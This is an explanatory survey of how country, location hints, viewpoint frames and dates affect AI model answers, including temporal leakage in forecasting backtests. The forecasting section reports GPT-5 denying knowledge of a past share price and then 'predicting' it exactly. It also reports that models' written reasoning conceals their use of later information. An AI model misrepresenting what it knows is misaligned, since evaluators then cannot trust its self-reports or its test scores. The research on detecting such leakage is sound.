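A country that changes a diagnosis is more serious than a metaphor about Kiribati, which does no harm and which some users may like. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tested two small models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, on health records from Bangladesh. Each record listed nine facts about a person, including age group, diabetes and anaemia, and the model had to answer 1 for chronic kidney disease or 0 for no disease. They selected the 156 people (65 with the disease and 91 without) whom both models classified correctly when the prompt gave the country as Bangladesh, then changed only the country in the prompt.

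Qwen3 detected all 65 cases when the prompt mentioned China, Pakistan or Spain, but only 50 when it mentioned Norway or Iceland, and 51 when it mentioned Afghanistan. Mistral missed two cases for Iceland and none for any other country, but for the United Arab Emirates it wrongly classified 20 of the 91 healthy people as ill.

Because the researchers kept only people whom the models had classified correctly, any change in classification had to count as an error. Among all 284 people in the data, changing the country might also have corrected some mistakes. This selection doesn't explain why Qwen3 got 15 cases wrong when the country was Norway and none when it was Spain.

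### When country is medical evidence

A model can be right to change its prediction with the country. Suppose the facts in a patient's record multiply the odds of kidney disease by six. If 20% of similar adults in one country have the disease, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If 10% have it in another country, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.67, a probability of 40%. A model that must answer yes or no should answer yes in the first country and no in the second for the same record.

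This is legitimate only if the countries differ in how common the disease is. Munira and Kabir found no consistent relation between the changes in the predictions and the actual rates. Qwen3 detected fewer cases for Norway, where kidney disease is relatively rare, but also for Tonga and Mauritius, where it is relatively common. A model that used the country as evidence of risk should have been more likely to diagnose the disease in those last two countries.

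The patient's country must also add information that the record doesn't already contain. If a country has more kidney disease only because its people are older, and the record gives the patient's age, raising the estimate because of the country counts age twice. The country can add even less when the record includes direct measurements. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease from how well the kidneys filter blood and how much protein is in the urine, and a persistently poor result means much the same in Norway as in Bangladesh.

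Sometimes a place the patient has visited matters more than where they live. If a patient has a fever, recent travel to a region where malaria is common is strong evidence of malaria. Country can also be too coarse a category, since models can lose accuracy when moved from one hospital to another in the same country.

Country affects how a patient's record should be read and which treatment should be chosen. A creatinine level of 90 is normal in micromoles per litre, the unit in much of Europe, but impossibly high in milligrams per decilitre, the usual unit in the US. Available drugs and official guidelines also vary by country. A model that ignored the country could give dangerous advice even when the diagnosis was correct.

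A tester could tell justified changes from unjustified ones by varying the country and asking the model for a probability instead of a yes or no. The probability should change in line with the known rates among otherwise similar patients in each country. A yes-or-no answer can't show whether changing the country moved the estimate from 51% to 49% or from 90% to 10%.

### Imprecise hints about location

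A location can be relevant but warrant only limited trust. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed five models street photos from 30 cities and asked where each was taken. They added a sentence such as "I took this photo near Bastille", which named a real place half a kilometre to six kilometres away. The hint was true but imprecise, as users' hints often are.

Models answered with the place named in the hint in 27.4% of cases when it was up to 1.5 km from the true location and in 24.6% when it was at least 3 km away. They couldn't tell the distance from the hint alone, but they could sometimes check the hint against the photo. Their typical error was well below the distance to the named place at sites they could usually locate without a hint, but about equal to it at the other sites, as if they had just repeated the hint.

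A nearby hint still helped most models, especially with photos that were hard to place. The exception was Gemini 3.6 Flash. At the sites that were easier to recognise, it was 8.4 points less accurate with a true nearby hint than with no hint.

Zhang and Wang also warned the models that the user's location might be inaccurate. The warning raised accuracy by 3.9 points at the recognisable sites but made no clear difference at the others, where the photo contained few clues to use instead. It also made answers less precise, and fewer named a specific building.

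In a related test, the models had to judge claims that a photo was taken within 150 metres of a named place, a check that a delivery company might use. They accepted 37.7% of the false claims, usually with high confidence. A company relying on this check would approve many deliveries to the wrong address.

### Asking, stating the scope and using a stored location

Asking the user is the most direct way to fill in a missing country, and Wang and Suresh recommend it for questions about taxes, work, healthcare and similar matters. The user has to send an extra message, so, as with rechecking old information, asking is worthwhile if a mistake is likely or harmful enough. If the model guesses wrong for one user in four and each error wastes 20 minutes, guessing wastes an average of five minutes per user, far longer than it takes to answer a short question. The average falls to about a second if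 the guess is wrong for one user in 1,000.

Clarifying questions also have to cover the right information. For US unemployment insurance, the answer depends on the state, usually the one where the person worked rather than where they live now. An agent working alone may have nobody to ask. When there is a user to ask, Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms.

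**Stating the assumed scope** takes only a few words. The reader in Munich who sees "In most US states, payments last up to 26 weeks" knows that the answer may not apply, and a reader in Ohio gets the answer without having to answer a question first. But the reader in Munich still doesn't have the German rule. Someone who skims may also miss the first four words, so the scope belongs at the start of the answer.

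*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) compares three replies to a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. It criticizes the reply that tenants "generally have 30 days" to file a claim for presenting a deadline as universal without specifying a jurisdiction. Refusing to give legal advice avoids the false claim but doesn't help the tenant. The better reply is that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant files the claim.

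**Answering for several countries** can serve more users, but it makes the answer longer, and each added rule may be wrong or outdated. It also requires choosing which countries to include. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favour countries with large populations, so in Spanish the models overrepresented Mexico and Spain and underrepresented Honduras and Bolivia. A Bolivian user could read a long comparison and still not find the rule for Bolivia. A short comparison is most useful when it shows how much the rules differ and prompts the user to name a country.

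**A stored location** saves the user from repeating it. It may come from a setting, the device or earlier conversations. None of these necessarily gives the country whose rules apply, because a device's location shows where its owner is today, not where the owner worked or pays tax. A German on holiday in Spain, for example, still needs the German rules on unemployment insurance.

Relevant earlier conversations are also hard to find. Many memory systems search for past conversations that resemble the new question, but a question about mobile carriers looks nothing like an old chat that revealed where the user lives. The *LUCid* benchmark deliberately pairs each question with the relevant conversations that resemble it least. On its hardest questions, which concerned age, location or religion, no system placed a relevant conversation among its first five results more than 3.2% of the time.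 When models received the right conversation directly, 82.6% of their answers to location questions suited the user's country.

Stored location also raises privacy problems. Col and Chan note that a company may supply location data for a technical purpose, such as logging or routing, and the model may then use it to shape answers without the user's knowledge or consent. A place name that leaks into the model's output can also reveal the user's location to others, for example if the user publishes a story the model wrote. Inferring a location from old chats is even more intrusive, because the user may never have meant to disclose it.

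Developers can reduce these risks by storing only the country or state, which is enough for most legal questions, and letting users see and change it. They can also keep the location out of the prompt until a question needs it, for instance by letting the model look it up with a tool. That may work better than training a model to ignore it. When Col and Chan fine-tuned two models on neutral answers, place names appeared about as often as before in one model's answers and more often in the other's.

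Better training could still help a model tailor its answer to a country once the country is identified. *MAPLE* (2026) proposes pretraining on text with information about its locale and tests whether the model's answer changes with the locale. This would help the model keep German and American rules apart, but it would not identify which rules a particular user needs.

For unemployment insurance, the best first reply is probably a short answer that states its scope, followed by a question about where the user worked. Wang and Suresh did not test such replies on users, so it is unclear how many people would notice and correct a wrong country in the first sentence.

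## Left, right and whose point of view

"Left" and "right" depend on a frame of reference, much as "now" depends on the date and "here" on the country. Suppose a viewer looks at a chair that faces them, with a ball on the floor beside it. The viewer sees the ball to the right of the chair, but someone sitting in the chair has it on their left. If the viewer takes a photo and asks a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) which side of the chair the ball is on, "left" and "right" are both defensible answers.

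### Relative, intrinsic and absolute frames

*Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996) distinguishes three frames that languages use for horizontal directions. A relative frame uses the viewer's left, right, front and back, as in "the ball is to the right of the chair." An intrinsic frame uses the chair's own sides, as in "the ball is on the chair's left." An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as compass directions, as in "the ball is east of the chair."

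Different changes to the scene affect each description. Every row of this table starts from the original scene:

| Change | Relative | Intrinsic | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | left | east |
| The viewer walks to the far side and looks back | left | left | east |
| Someone turns the chair to face away from the viewer | right | right | east |
| The whole scene, including the viewer, turns by 180° | right | left | west |

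An intrinsic description relates the ball to the chair. A relative description also needs a viewpoint, which isn't always the speaker's, as in "to the right of the lamp, from your point of view".

Most AI papers instead use "egocentric" and "allocentric", which only specify whether the origin is the observer or something else. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) roughly equates the relative frame with the egocentric one and counts the intrinsic and absolute frames as two kinds of allocentric frame. In tests of vision-language models, "egocentric" usually means the camera's view and "allocentric" the view from an object or person in the picture. These tests rarely use compass directions, since few photos show which way is north.

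Languages differ in the frames they use. Majid and colleagues report that speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only the absolute frame and would say "There's an ant on your south leg". Levinson showed people a row of toy animals, turned the people around 180 degrees and asked them to rebuild the row on another table. 95% of Dutch speakers kept the animals facing the same way relative to their own bodies in at least four of five trials. Among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that uses "uphill" and "downhill" as fixed bearings, 75% kept the compass direction instead.

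### Converting one frame into another

To convert a position, move the origin and then turn the axes:

p′ = Rᵀ(p − o)

Here *p* is the old position, *o* is the new origin and *p′* is the new position. The columns of the matrix *R* are the new frame's right and forward directions, and multiplying by its transpose, *Rᵀ*, gives how far the object lies along each direction.

The viewer is at (0, 0), and coordinates give metres east, then metres north. The chair is at (0, 3) and the ball is at (1, 3). The chair faces south, so its forward direction is (0, −1) and its right is west, (−1, 0). Subtracting the chair's position from the ball's gives (1, 0). The ball's distance to the chair's right is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1, and its distance forward is 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0. The ball is therefore one metre to the chair's left. The reverse conversion, from the chair's coordinates to the viewer's, is p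 = Rp′ + o.

A model that skips the rotation gives the direction as it appears in the image, so it reverses left and right whenever the chair faces the camera and answers correctly whenever the chair faces away.

### COMFORT and later tests

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on a benchmark called COMFORT. In its computer-generated images, a basketball circles an object with a clear front, such as a car or a sofa, in steps of 10 degrees while a person stands nearby. The model has to say whether, for example, the ball is to the right of the car. Some questions specify the camera's, the person's or the car's point of view, and others don't specify one.

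Because models tend to answer "yes", the researchers compared the probability of "yes" with the curve (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the one in the question. The curve is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are opposite. The model seems to be using the frame whose curve fits best.

When the question named no viewpoint, the answers of six of the nine models fitted the camera's frame best. The other three models, which showed no clear preference, were also bad at recognising the objects in the images. English speakers usually use the camera's frame, so this preference is not a mistake. The models failed when the question asked for another frame. GPT-4o answered 78.3% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint but averaged about 51% from the other two viewpoints, which is close to guessing.

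Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using machine-translated questions. It favoured a relative frame in nearly all of them and applied English conventions even in languages whose speakers use different ones. A ball has no front of its own. English speakers treat the side nearer to them as its front and keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers usually call the far side the front, while the Tamil convention reverses the speaker's left and right as well as front and back. GPT-4o's answers in both languages fitted the English convention best.

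Models had the same difficulty with changing viewpoint in later tests. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 103 models had to work out how a string of characters looks to someone on the opposite side. Most scored below chance, and about three quarters of the errors matched the camera's view. The models could usually reason about what another person sees and rotated strings better than chance, but they failed when they had to do both.

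In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models studied a picture of a scene and then had to recognise the scene from the same or another angle:

| Change of viewpoint | Human | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 45° | 90% | 35% | 45% |
| 90° | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| 135° | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| 180° | 75% | 45% | 45% |

Each figure comes from about 20 trials, and the human column apparently comes from one person, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.6 Luna's drop from 100% to 35% after a 45-degree turn is too large to be chance.

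Newer models are better at combining several views. On a three-dimensional task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.3%.

### Whose left a caption means

*Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the captions in the training data. If a man faces the camera and a bag is on the left of the picture, one caption may put the bag to the left of the man and another to his right. The first is correct from the viewer's point of view and the second from the man's, but captions rarely state which frame they use. A model trained on them learns an average over frames, as the flu model learned an average over seasons.

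Lee and colleagues suspect a related bias, that models are trained on few examples of other frames of reference because people naturally describe a picture on a screen from their own side of it.

To support their explanation, Wang and colleagues withheld the images from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy fell by 14.8 points on egocentric questions but rose by 1.1 points on allocentric ones. They conclude that the image interferes with allocentric reasoning. The 1.1-point rise is weak evidence for that, since a model that got nothing useful from the image would also score about the same without it. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one on captions that state the frame and one on captions that don't.

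### Calculating the viewpoint outside the model

Allocentric Perceiver leaves the change of viewpoint to ordinary code and needs no further training of the model. It works in four steps:

1. The model lists the objects in the question, and image-recognition programs locate them.
2. A depth-estimation program converts their pixels into points in three-dimensional space.
3. The system chooses an origin and a forward direction. For a person, a program estimates where the head is pointing. For a chair or an animal, the model answers several differently worded questions about which way it faces, and the system takes a vote. For "standing at the table facing the door", forward is the direction from the table to the door.
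4. Code applies the conversion formula and writes the new coordinates as text. The model answers from this text without seeing the image.

The method raised each of the four models' average accuracy on allocentric questions by 8.3 to 11.0 points. The smallest model reached 41.3% and GPT-4o reached 50.8%, compared with 34.0% for guessing. On two-choice questions about an object's left side, all four had scored below the 50% expected from guessing, as they would if they often skipped the rotation. With the method, they scored between 51.3% and 66.8%.

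Questions that required the model to imagine standing in one place and facing another remained hard, with scores from 28.9% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The formula is exact, so the remaining errors must come from its inputs or from how the model reads the coordinates. If the system labels a chair as facing the camera when it faces away, that one error will make the code swap left and right and return the wrong side.

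Training can also help, but often only with some of the questions. SenseNova-SI, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on spatial tasks, averaged 44.0% on the allocentric questions, better than the same base model with Allocentric Perceiver. But it lost 3.4 points on the egocentric questions and scored only 34.8% on questions about an object's left side. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (Leonard, 2026) gave a model special tokens that encode which way a person or object faces. This improved the model's accuracy, and the analysis suggests that the original model already contained some information about orientation but did not use it well.

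### Training a model to state both views

In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) address answers that don't specify a frame of reference. When they asked five models questions that specified no frame, between 94.6% and 100% of the answers didn't specify one either.

AlloEgo-VLM receives an image and an ordinary question, such as "Where is the plant?". If a small classifier detects that the question is about direction, the system switches on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on about 4,000 examples. The adapter makes the model follow a fixed template that covers which way each object faces, where each is in the image, how they are placed from the observer's view, and how they are placed from the reference object's view. The model has to infer the reference object's view from the facing direction it has just written down, without calculating coordinates.

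GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 by their similarity to human-checked ones. The allocentric part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers scored 4.16 with detailed instructions alone and 6.25 with the adapter. GPT-4o's own answers scored 5.91 with the same instructions.

The researchers also put the system in a simulated robot and gave it commands such as "find the plant right of the sofa". The table shows successful searches out of ten:

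| Reference object | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Table with no front | 10 | 10 |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0 | 10 |
| Chair facing the robot | 2 | 10 |
| Chair facing left | 10 | 8 |
| Person facing the robot | 2 | 4 |
| Wheelchair facing away | 10 | 5 |

The total rose from 34 to 47 out of 60. But for objects with a front, the researchers counted only the object's own frame as correct, although the commands did not specify it. A robot that goes to the side of the sofa on the robot's own right has followed the usual English reading, so part of the gain comes from which answer the researchers chose to count as correct. When the command included "from your perspective", the adapter's success rate was about 82%, the same as with detailed instructions alone.

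The adapter's remaining failures mostly involve judging which way something faces. A chair seen from the side hides part of its shape, and backlighting made it hard to tell which way the person faced. The wheelchair faced the same way as the robot, so both frames gave the same answer and the base model needed no conversion. The adapter did worse than the base model here because it sometimes misjudged the wheelchair's direction.

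### Which side of the sofa

Unless a question names the frame of reference, a wrong answer doesn't show that a model can't change viewpoint. "From the sofa's own point of view, is the plant on the left or the right?" has one correct answer, but "Is the plant left or right of the sofa?" may have two, and a good reply gives both. For the chair and the ball, such a reply could be "On the right as you look at the chair, which is the chair's own left."

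Suppose a sofa faces a robot, with a plant at each end, and a user sitting on the sofa sends the robot to the plant "right of the sofa". The robot has to choose one plant. The user probably means the one on their own right, which is on the left in the robot's camera image. A robot that uses the camera's frame goes to the wrong plant, and may then water or remove it.

A robot that always adopts the user's viewpoint can still misunderstand requests. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people described things from the robot's side to help it understand. In an example from *Mirror Eyes* (2025), someone asks for "the can on the left" and means the robot's left, but the robot takes it as the speaker's. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) notes that people also switch frames within a conversation without announcing it, so a robot can't rely on one stored preference per user.

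The robot can instead work out which plant the instruction refers to in each plausible frame of reference. If it is the same plant in every frame, because the sofa faces away or there is only one plant, the robot can go ahead. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous when the robot would have to either make a dangerous guess or ask. When an instruction is ambiguous, "The plant by the window or the one by the door?" is a better question than "My left or yours?" because it avoids directions.

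Developers who write the instructions themselves can state the frame in advance. *ARS* (2026) found that a standard robot task involving mugs used "left" and "right" without a frame, so it specified that the directions were the robot's. The prompt in *MotorMind* (2026) specifies that "left" in the description of the goal refers to the image from a fixed camera, while "left" in a movement command refers to the robot's base. If that camera faces the robot from across a table, the robot has to move left to reach a cup on the right of the image.

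## Hindsight in tests of forecasting

Ignoring the date usually makes a model's answers worse, but in a test of forecasting it can make them look better. Researchers can test how well a model predicts events by asking it about the future and waiting months or years for the outcomes. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about past events whose outcomes are already known. For example, researchers might set the reference date to 1 January 2023, ask how likely a country is to enter a recession by the end of that year, and score the answer immediately.

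The test is fair only if the forecast uses no information from after the reference date. Using later information is called temporal leakage. A model trained on text up to 2025 may have read that the recession happened, so it can remember the outcome instead of predicting it. Leakage can occur even if the model never saw the test question or its answer, because articles from 2024 about layoffs and interest rates reflect what happened to the economy in 2023.

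Leakage can make a useless system look profitable. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work in which the returns of AI trading systems vanished once the test period passed the models' knowledge cutoff.

Most of the studies below use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

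### Search results from after the reference date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers often rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question, all supposedly from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model labelled the pages, and its labels agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample.

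Later information leaked in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea had a sidebar mentioning a launch in December 2023. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 mentioned no war, which settled whether one would begin by 2024.

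The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 questions for which a page had revealed the outcome. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as without any search, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. All the questions opened after the model's knowledge cutoff, so memory is unlikely to explain the improvement. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with a revealing page.

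Even an old page can leak information about later events through its rank in search results. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which only became world-famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. To prevent this, researchers can store dated copies of web pages and search them with a simple method that uses no data from after the cutoff date, though the results will probably be less relevant.

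### Skill, recency and leakage

Developers can't filter a model's memory by date in the same way. The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, on the assumption that a model with no leakage should do about equally well on both.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable because a backtest score combines skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the test is meant to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage of knowing more about the period near the cutoff, and leakage is knowledge of the outcomes. Recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff, so a drop in performance after it could come from either.

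The researchers demonstrated the problem on five leading models, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized the answers. They split each model's questions at the median date and measured how much its forecasts improved on those of human forecasters in each half. Four of the five models did significantly better on this measure in the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. Someone using the usual check would have wrongly concluded that answers had leaked into the training data of these four.

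Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate the components, however many questions there are. Let *m* be the average error that researchers observe before the cutoff, *m₀* the error the model would have made without leakage, and *L* the reduction due to leakage. Then

m = m₀ − L

and the backtest reveals only *m*. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.10 before its cutoff and 0.20 after. Its honest score before the cutoff may also have been 0.10, in which case there is no leakage and recency explains the difference. It may have been 0.20, which would mean leakage of 0.10. The scores themselves would even allow an honest score of 1, the worst possible. More questions make the 0.10 more precise but reveal nothing about *m₀*. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is clean, because leakage may have compensated for harder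 questions.

### Why a little leakage matters

To estimate how much leakage improves a score, Zhang and Stadie assume that it moves the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast *h* to the outcome *Y*:

P = (1 − w)h + wY

The distance left between forecast and outcome is 1 − *w* times what it was, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest error, b₀ = (h − Y)². Leakage therefore reduces the error by

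b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, so b₀ is 0.36. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, and the squared error falls to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what the model would gain by memorizing the outcome completely. With *w* at 0.3, the reduction is still 51% of the full gain.

The reduction also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the error would have been 0.01, and the same half leak would have reduced it by 0.0075, 36 times less. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated, because a few leaks of surprising outcomes can matter more than many leaks of expected ones.

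### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the scores are not enough, Zhang and Stadie use outside information to estimate what the error would be without leakage. One method compares errors just before and just after the cutoff date. Without leakage, performance should change smoothly over time, and leakage should stop at the cutoff. If the average error is 0.12 for events just before the cutoff and 0.17 for events just after, the jump of 0.05 measures how much leakage lowered the error near that date.

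This method depends on knowing the cutoff accurately and gives little information about earlier events. It can also underestimate leakage, because sparse training data for the last months before a cutoff make the jump smaller.

The other method compares the model with a clean one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's error rises by 0.06 from the earlier questions to the later ones, while the clean model's error rises by 0.04 on the same questions. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02. The clean model can be worse overall, but the estimate is valid only if both models' errors would change by the same amount without leakage.

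A weak comparison model often fails this condition because it makes little use of recent knowledge. Its error hardly rises, so the method counts the tested model's recency as leakage. Zhang and Stadie's leakage estimate for a Qwen3.5 model was not significantly above zero with GPT-5 as the comparison, but it rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

The researchers also tested their methods on leakage they created themselves. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy's were the same documents with the outcomes removed. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 it was 0.063 better. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the effect on the hardest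 questions.

The first copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, and the second showed no significant jump. But the true average improvement was only 0.024. Most of the outcomes in the documents were "no", so the first copy had also learned to favour "no", which worsened its forecasts after the cutoff. A jump can therefore show that a model is contaminated without giving the exact amount to subtract from its score.

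### Results on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. When they used GPT-5 as the clean model, none of the five models tested showed significant leakage, although all five had seemed to leak under the usual check.

The tests could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05, and in some cases 0.11, so these results don't show that the models are free of hindsight. An effect of 0.05 would make a forecaster who scores 0.20 appear to score 0.15.

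A third comparison used ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks about unresolved events and keeps the forecasts that models made at the time. Compared with such forecasts from two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and the earlier comparison had given an estimate of 0.034 for the same model, which was not significant. The evidence for leakage in GPT-5.5 is therefore suggestive but not strong.

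The method worked as expected on a set of dated programming problems already known to have leaked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had an advantage of 9 to 10 percentage points on problems from just before its own cutoff, and neither had a significant jump at any other date.

### What models know and what they claim to know

Researchers could try asking a model which outcomes it already knows and excluding those from the test. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* using FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts include inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. For each fact, a model chose among three or four possible values and, in a separate prompt, chose whether to claim it knew the answer.

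Some values barely change from month to month, so a model could get them right by repeating the previous month's value. The researchers removed these cases and measured knowledge on the remaining 1,340 "controlled" facts. Guessing would be correct about 27% of the time.

They also asked the models to predict each value, with and without an instruction to assume that today is a date just before the period in question:

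| Model | Controlled facts correct (%) | Facts it claims to know (%) | Claims of knowledge without and with a past date (%) | Accuracy without and with a past date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 48 | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 |

The first two columns cover different sets of facts, so they don't directly show how often GPT-5 wrongly denied knowing something. But GPT-5 gave correct answers for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. Removing only the outcomes it says it knows would leave many others that it knows in the backtest.

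Giving GPT-5 a past date made it stop claiming knowledge but hardly affected its accuracy. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021. It then "predicted" the correct price, $55.51, which would count as an impressive forecast in a backtest.

In practice, a model's knowledge can also end well before its developer's stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to about chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters earlier. Its output still included claims to know facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5's measured cutoff matched its stated one.

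Qian and colleagues suggest measuring a model's cutoff in this way before choosing the period for a backtest. *FinCutBench* (2026) provides a monthly set of financial questions for the same purpose. But a model that can't give an exact share price from 2022 may still have learned that shares fell that year, which can improve a forecast considerably. A backtest of Llama-3.3-70B that starts in late 2021 would therefore be risky. When the stated cutoff is later than the measured one, it is safer to use the stated cutoff.

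Developers may add data from after a model's stated cutoff during post-training, so the model may know about later events. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff or using the model's release date instead. The training data can't be more recent than the release date unless the developer changes the model afterwards.

### Instructions to ignore later events

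Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt can make a model simulate an earlier knowledge cutoff. Three models followed the instruction on about 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president, and on 70.0% of questions about words whose meanings had changed. They succeeded in only 19.2% of cases where an event after the simulated cutoff affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, although the question doesn't mention it. Forecasting questions are often indirect in this way.

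Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff and recall relevant facts with dates before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1%, perhaps because the model then recalled later events. The result with the basic instruction also depends on the test. Given the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' study and on 57% in Asai, Lin and colleagues' study, which used a filtered set of the questions.

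In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to make forecasts using only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' Brier scores on events before and after their training cutoffs. Recency or easier questions could explain part of this gap.

A second comparison partly answers this objection. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, did better than GPT-5.1, which did not (0.136 compared with 0.204, where lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 compared with 0.21). DeepSeek therefore had an advantage only where it could have known the outcomes, though its more recent background knowledge may also have helped.

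A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used later information. Among models trained for reasoning, 98.8% of the written explanations contained no reference to later information, but these models had a larger gap than the others.

### Checking claims and training models

TimeSPEC checks a forecast's reasoning one claim at a time. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) describe the method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*:

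1. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into separate claims and looks up when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again for older evidence, and the checker repeats its work.
4. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the approved claims.

The researchers measured leakage as the share of a forecast's reasoning that came from later information, weighting each claim by how much it influenced the forecast. On 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs, TimeSPEC cut this share for Qwen3.5-35B from 13.1% with date-filtered search alone to 1.8%. The model's Brier score got worse by only 0.015.

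Zhang and Stadie (the same two researchers) instead trained models to avoid later evidence. Their method, described in *TEMPO* (2026), has a model write several answers to each question and list its evidence with dates. If any answer in the group uses evidence from after the reference date, the training rewards answers for having fewer such items. Once all the answers are clean, it rewards accurate predictions. One test asked Qwen3.5-35B to rank five companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic hit the stock market:

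| Method | Claims from after the reference date (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 12.7 | 0.690 |
| Date-filtered search | 6.8 | 0.603 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.5 | 0.590 |
| TEMPO | 2.4 | 0.630 |

On similar questions from after its cutoff, the model scored 0.497 with the instruction only, close to the 0.5 that a random ranking would average. The researchers take TEMPO's higher score as evidence of real forecasting ability, but it could also come from hindsight that the model no longer mentions. TEMPO rewards accurate predictions of past events that the model may remember, and it penalizes only the later evidence that the model writes down. Testing the TEMPO-trained model on events after its cutoff would help distinguish between these explanations.

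TimeSPEC has a similar weakness. The model that makes the final forecast still has all its knowledge of later events, which can affect how it weighs the approved claims. The checks therefore work better against leaks from search, where the information appears in the text, than against leaks from memory.

### Models trained only on older text

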